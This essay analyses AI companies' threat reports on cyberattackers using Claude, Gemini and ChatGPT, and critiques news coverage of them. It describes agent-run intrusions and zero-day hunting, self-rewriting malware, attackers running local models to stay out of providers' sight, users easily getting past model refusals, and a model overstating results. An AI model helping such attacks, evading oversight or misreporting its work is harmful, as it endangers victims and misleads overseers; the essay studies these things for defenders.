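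The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took the complete development software for a drone's vision system, which it spent several days analysing. It also took mail records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic counted the organisations targeted, including some that appeared only in the group's plans or research.

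Sources outside Anthropic support part of this case. The group had compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had already described that campaign and attributed it to part of Midnight Blizzard, as The Record's *Russian hackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi networks to spy on travelers, Microsoft says* reported. The Hacker News' *Hijacked Hotel Wi-Fi Pushes Fake Updates to Deliver Surveillance Malware* (2026) added that the security company ReliaQuest had investigated some of the affected networks. These accounts support the attribution and show that the attacks took place, but they don't confirm how much of the work Claude did.

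Anthropic concluded that AI had, "at least in theory", shifted the burden back to defenders, because an attacker could now repair malware faster than defenders could learn to recognise it. This is most serious for defences that look for known malware. Defenders can also look for suspicious behaviour, such as an unfamiliar device joining an employee's account, which new code alone does not hide.

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking operation in Hunan, used agents to look for zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. The agents examined the software inside network equipment, proposed flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies in the group's own lab. Some of this work continued while the operators were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic calls possible zero-days in a month. Some may not be real, because Claude has a record of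 overstating results, but the group did confirm several flaws in a major security product.

One of GTG-10007's undergraduates had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations, took student data from an education company and obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Thirteen AI agents also collected public material, including US military and government pages, on a schedule. Anthropic called the operation espionage, but when the operators themselves worked inside networks, the victims were all in China. That is odd for a group serving Beijing and is another reason to be careful about calling it state-backed.

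Lakshmanan's list also included criminals and an activist. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did "nearly all of the work". In another case, an attacker went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried but failed to access an unreleased Claude model. A French-speaking activist targeted European political parties and took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions.

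The activist ran the whole campaign on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use an AI model at the key owner's expense. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from its owner, so banning the attacker's own account is not enough to stop it.

Anthropic said these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It made this judgement about uplift without comparing the attackers with similar ones who didn't use AI. The speed of the thefts makes the judgement plausible, particularly for the individuals. Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the attackers still depended on familiar ways in, such as phishing, stolen passwords and software flaws.

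These cases are also unusual, since Anthropic chose them as its "most notable and novel". Martin pointed out that the company gave no overall figures for misuse. It did, however, publish indicators of compromise for several cases, as critics had wanted a year earlier. An earlier Anthropic study covered 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was making attack tools such as malware, found in 67.3% of the accounts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Attackers can write malware without an agent, so the figure doesn't show how common automated attacks are.

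### What Google saw

Google's reports are a useful check because Google also investigates break-ins through its Mandiant unit, so it doesn't depend on one model's logs. In February 2026, three months after Anthropic announced GTG-1002, Google still described productivity gains and reported no comparable automation of attacks with Gemini. Hackers may have preferred Claude Code for automating attacks, or Google may have missed similar use of Gemini.

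In May Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery "may have prevented" that. The Verge Today's *Google ai zero day exploit stopped* quoted Google's researchers as saying they did not believe the attacker had used Gemini. SiliconANGLE later called the exploit the first "confirmed" case of its kind, a stronger claim than Google's. The case showed AI helping to write an exploit, but a person could still have run the attack.

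By September Google had found a real break-in that used AI agents. An attacker who wanted money entered an organisation's cloud systems between April and June and set up agents to scan for weaknesses and collect passwords. The agents followed written instructions and fixed errors as they went. CyberInsider reported that the attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours. A suspected Chinese espionage group also tried to design an automated attack system with Gemini, but Google disabled the accounts and other assets the group was using before it got any further.

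Even so, Google said it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets, and SecurityBrief Asia reported that Google considered the change incremental. Two days later, Anthropic described agents that had tested and attacked companies' live systems without supervision. Both findings can be true, because Google was referring to complete systems that find and exploit new flaws on their own, while people still chose the targets in Anthropic's cases.

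Google changed its assessment on 16 November. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) described a system that Google named "exploit_agent". It watches for security fixes in widely used software, works out what flaw each one repairs, and writes and launches an attack on systems that may not have the fix yet. GTG-1002's hackers had approved each major step of their attack, but Google believes this was the first attack in which no person took part at any stage of the intrusion.

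The attackers targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Google called them Russian-speaking based on comments in the code, but did not name a group or government. Someone still had to build the system and give it access to AI models, so "fully automated" describes only the intrusion.

Google's investigators found the attackers' code and data about victims on a server, whereas Anthropic had worked mainly from records of Claude's use. The difference matters because exploit_agent used some models that ran on the attackers' own machines. No AI company can see requests to these models or ban the user, so investigators have to rely on traces left on servers and victims' networks. The tools left many traces because they worked quickly at the expense of stealth.

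Google also saw attackers use freely available agent frameworks against a US aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia. Anthropic had warned in September that such frameworks let anyone copy much of GTG-1002's method.

Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026, by Google's count, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but the count does not show how they found each one. Many AI-written attacks fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

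## How the articles match the reports they summarise

The Hacker News' articles mostly reproduce the companies' findings accurately, and the worst distortions are in headlines and individual sentences. The articles rarely include anyone who might disagree with the company. Five articles from 2025, covering two reports from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic, include only one outside source between them, which the site added after publication. None of the five quotes a victim.

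### How the articles are built

An article usually opens with the company's main claim. A few cases get several paragraphs each, with long quotations from the report, and the rest go into a list with a sentence or so per case. The Hacker News listed eight other misuses of Claude below its account of GTG-2002, the extortion case. The Chinese campaign in Vietnam got about as much space in that list as a Telegram bot for romance scammers. Readers can't judge from the list how strong the evidence for each case is.

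The articles often end with related news. The article on OpenAI's October 2025 report closes with two quotations from Anthropic about Petri, its new tool for testing how models behave. Petri had no connection to OpenAI's cases.

The site also adds its own background. Google's January 2025 report named FraudGPT and WormGPT, two chatbots without safety limits that criminals sell, and The Hacker News added WolfGPT, EscapeGPT and GhostGPT. It also noted that APT42 had posed as journalists and event organisers in an earlier campaign. In June 2025 The Hacker News gave four other names for the Chinese group APT5 and five for APT15, so a security team that knows APT5 as Manganese can match OpenAI's findings to its own records.

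Only some of the omissions favour the company. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for fraud. The Hacker News left out this flattering figure, along with OpenAI's admission that it could not verify what the Russian-language malware developer did outside ChatGPT. The second omission matters more, because readers need to know the limits of the company's evidence.

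### The missing "not"

The most serious error is in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Russian, North Korean, and Chinese Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks* (2025), which says OpenAI "reiterated" that its tools "provided the threat actors with novel capabilities" unavailable from public sources.

OpenAI had reported the reverse, finding "no evidence" that its models had given the Russian-language developer any such capabilities. It reached similar conclusions about the other two hacking clusters and in the report's summary. OpenAI later republished the Russian-language case as a separate page, with the same finding.

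Someone at the site most likely left out a "not" by mistake. With "did not provide", the sentence would fit both the report and its own second half, where the tools brought only "incremental efficiency". "Reiterated" also makes sense only with the "not", because OpenAI had been reporting limited help since February 2024.

The slip is much worse than an ordinary typo because whether AI gives attackers new abilities is one of the main questions in these reports. Anyone who took the sentence literally would think OpenAI had admitted that ChatGPT gave hackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, which would have been the biggest news in the report. The error made OpenAI look worse, so it is not a sign of favouritism towards the company. The Hacker News had still not corrected it in mid-December 2025, more than two months after publication.

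Even the corrected sentence would be slightly too strong for the Russian-language case, because finding no evidence of new capabilities does not establish that there were none.

### The malware that rewrote itself "hourly"

*Google Uncovers PROMPTFLUX Malware That Uses Gemini AI to Rewrite Its Code Hourly* appeared in The Hacker News on 5 November 2025, the day Google published its report. PROMPTFLUX is designed to request new versions of its own code from Gemini, which could help it get past antivirus software that recognises known files. The headline suggests that the malware changes every hour on victims' computers.

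Google described PROMPTFLUX as much less developed. It called the program "experimental" and said it could not break into a victim's network or device. The program's author had disabled the function that updates the code and had limited its requests to Gemini. The hourly rewriting came from a prompt in one of several variants. Google judged that the author was still developing or testing the program, not using it in attacks.

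Most of these qualifications are in the body of the article. The first sentence includes the word "experimental", and later paragraphs mention the disabled function and attribute the hourly rewriting to one version. Readers have to reach the eighth paragraph to learn that PROMPTFLUX couldn't compromise anyone. The article doesn't mention the limit on requests or that Google had disabled the accounts and other assets behind the program. Readers would get roughly the right picture from the whole article, but not from the headline alone.

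Google encouraged the stronger reading by opening its report with the claim that attackers were using new AI-enabled malware in active operations. Its short announcement of the report (Google, 2025) listed malware that can "change its code on the fly" without mentioning that PROMPTFLUX was unfinished.

Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) went further than The Hacker News' opening by claiming that PROMPTFLUX and a second program, PROMPTSTEAL, changed their behaviour "mid-attack". But Axios also explained that Google's researchers had found PROMPTFLUX by searching uploads to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, for code that contacted Gemini. They had therefore not found it on a victim's computer. Its developer seemed to be uploading new versions to VirusTotal to see whether antivirus programs caught them.

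PROMPTSTEAL deserved the headline more, but The Hacker News gave it one item in a list. The Russian group APT28 used it against Ukraine, and Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations. The program prompted a model for commands to gather information about the computer and copy the user's documents, then ran them.

The Hacker News (2025) later updated the article with criticism from the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who accused companies of "overblowing the significance of AI slop malware". Hutchins argued that the prompt was based on the false assumption that Gemini knew how to evade antivirus software, and that nothing ensured the new code would work or differ from the old. His criticism goes beyond Google's caveats because it means the method might fail even in a finished program.

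The revision also fixed a grammatical slip but left a factual error. Both versions call APT41 Iranian, whereas Google identified it as Chinese.

### Other headlines and figures

The number 57 in the title of The Hacker News' *Google: Over 57 Nation-State Threat Groups Using AI for Cyber Operations* (2025) does not appear in Google's report, but Google's counts for four countries add up to it.

| Country | Hacking groups | Influence groups |
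|---|---|---|
| Iran | Over 10 | 8 |
| China | Over 20 | 3 |
| North Korea | 9 | None listed |
| Russia | 3 | 4 |
| Total | Over 42 | 15 |

The sum is correct, but "cyber operations" poorly describes what all these groups were doing. Fifteen of them ran influence operations, which the article's first sentence partly makes clear by referring to "cyber and information operations". Google also judged that most of the Russian hacking groups' limited use appeared benign. The total isn't a worldwide count either, because it excludes hacking groups from the many other countries where Google saw such use.

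*Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks* (Lazzaro, 2025) covered the same report for Fortune on the same day. Its headline includes Google's main reservation, that Gemini hasn't made new attacks possible. The Hacker News quoted that reservation in its second paragraph, so the two articles differ more in emphasis than in fact.

A June 2025 headline in The Hacker News wrongly includes Iranians among "Russian, Iranian and Chinese Hacker Groups". The only Iranian case in the article is Storm-2035, an influence operation that used ChatGPT to write short comments for fake X accounts. The accounts posed as residents of countries such as the US and Britain and supported causes including Scottish independence and Palestinian rights. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) labels the case "recidivist influence activity", because the company had already banned the operation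 once, and the report's table of contents lists it separately from the hacking cases. The error is confined to the headline, as the article's opening sentence mentions only Russian-speaking and Chinese hackers.

The GTG-2002 article repeats Anthropic's inconsistency about the ransom demands. It gives $500,000 as the maximum in one paragraph and mentions demands above that amount in another. Asking Anthropic might have settled which was right, and Lakshmanan could at least have told readers that the figures conflicted.

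### What other writers added

The same article ends by calling the cases further evidence that criminals are abusing AI "at speed and at scale". A company's selection of case studies can show speed but not scale. Martin pointed out in The Record that Anthropic's September 2026 report lacks overall figures, without which outsiders can't tell whether its cases are typical. Martin also credited Anthropic with more detailed analysis than OpenAI offered.

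Martin quoted David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google. Agranovich predicted that some coverage would say Claude "was used to" do something bad without explaining that the public knew only because Anthropic had investigated. Lakshmanan's headline of the same day, *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims*, has this form. Agranovich also warned that companies would stop sharing their findings if nobody encouraged or required them to. Google publishes threat reports too, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his warning is reasonable because a company that hides misuse avoids bad headlines.

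A day after OpenAI's June 2025 report, the security writer Bruce Schneier raised a different limitation in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025). He called such reports a "brief window", because he expected attackers to be running models on their own machines by the following year, where the companies would no longer see them. The prediction was too sweeping, since Anthropic still had enough evidence for its long report in September 2026. By November, though, Google had found an attack system that ran some of its models locally. The Hacker News' article on OpenAI's report, published three days after Schneier's post, had no comparable warning.

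### The case for close summary

Few people will read these reports in full. OpenAI published its June 2025 report, which is about 46 pages long, on a Thursday, and by Monday morning The Hacker News had published a summary that takes several minutes to read. Its summary of the October report appeared a day after the report. Google shared its November report with the site, which published an article within hours. This speed helps security teams that need to know whether a group they track has started using AI.

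Because The Hacker News summarises the reports closely, it also usually keeps the companies' hedges, such as "likely" and "appeared". There are exceptions, such as its unqualified statement that one of OpenAI's October clusters came from North Korea.

The articles reach people who would never open the original reports, sometimes through other sites. dev.ua's *OpenAI detected and blocked hackers from Russia, China, and North Korea* credited The Hacker News for its account of the October report. Copies repeat any mistakes in the articles and may not include later corrections. At least one other site still carries the first version of the PROMPTFLUX article, without Hutchins's criticism.

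The need to publish quickly only partly explains the lack of outside comment. Independent researchers need time to read a report, but asking the company a question or adding a sentence on what its report leaves out need not delay an article much. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, for example, included a Google spokesperson's answer about when the company had done its research.

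### Evidence from attackers' own machines

Even if journalists asked better questions, they would still depend on evidence that the AI companies hold. Cisco Talos, the technology company Cisco's threat research group, found another source in files that attackers had left behind while using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. It published a study of the files in August 2026. Coding tools like these keep logs of a user's prompts on the user's own machine. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that the attackers had accidentally exposed the files online.

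Talos sorted the activity into writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and searching for software flaws. It then described individual cases and estimated each operator's skill. When a model refused a request, most users got past the refusal without sophisticated techniques.

| Operator | What the AI did | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Wrote the tool, then resisted further requests | The operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
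| Bulk emailer | Built and maintained a system for tens of millions of contacts | The emails failed a standard authenticity check throughout the logs |
| French-speaking data thief | Turned public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords | Data from 54 systems, with 9,180 on the target list |
| Spanish-speaking criminal | Searched Telegram apps for flaws, partly on its own | A stolen database with more than 1,300 users |
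| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Ran over 500 commands in 64 sessions | About 1.9 million password guesses in one log, none successful |
| Chinese-speaking operator | Took over 4,200 actions in two sessions | Access to recordings from private cameras, but a failed attempt to take over the server |

These records include attackers' failures that might not appear in a company's selection of notable cases. The French-speaking thief, for example, got data from about 0.6% of the systems on the list. The study also covered attackers' use of different companies' products. According to the logs, when one model refused to help the Spanish-speaking criminal, the criminal switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. The company behind the first model might have seen only the refusal.

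The sample is biased because it includes only people careless enough to expose their files. Talos gave no total for the logs or attackers, so its study can't show how common this activity is. Many cases involve criminals or people who said they were authorised testers, which makes the study weak evidence about state-backed groups. Talos is also part of Cisco, which sells security products.

One Turkish-speaking operator had as many as 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency at once and used AI throughout the servers behind the operation. But Talos was careful to say that the recovered conversations didn't connect AI to the mining tools.

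The attack that Google claimed in November 2026 was the first with no human involvement probably wasn't, unless Google was using a stricter definition. Three months earlier, Talos had described Hephaestus, a set of tools that divided an attack among more than a dozen specialised agents. It could go from researching a victim to securing lasting access without human action, and its operators had broken into several targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

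The study also complicates Anthropic's claim, which Lakshmanan reported in September, that AI has closed the gap between state-backed groups and individuals. Talos found that results depended heavily on the attacker's existing skill. Novices could produce working tools but struggled to improve or repair them, while experts built systems for finding one unknown flaw after another. AI may therefore let individuals do far more than before but still leave them well behind skilled state-backed groups using the same models.
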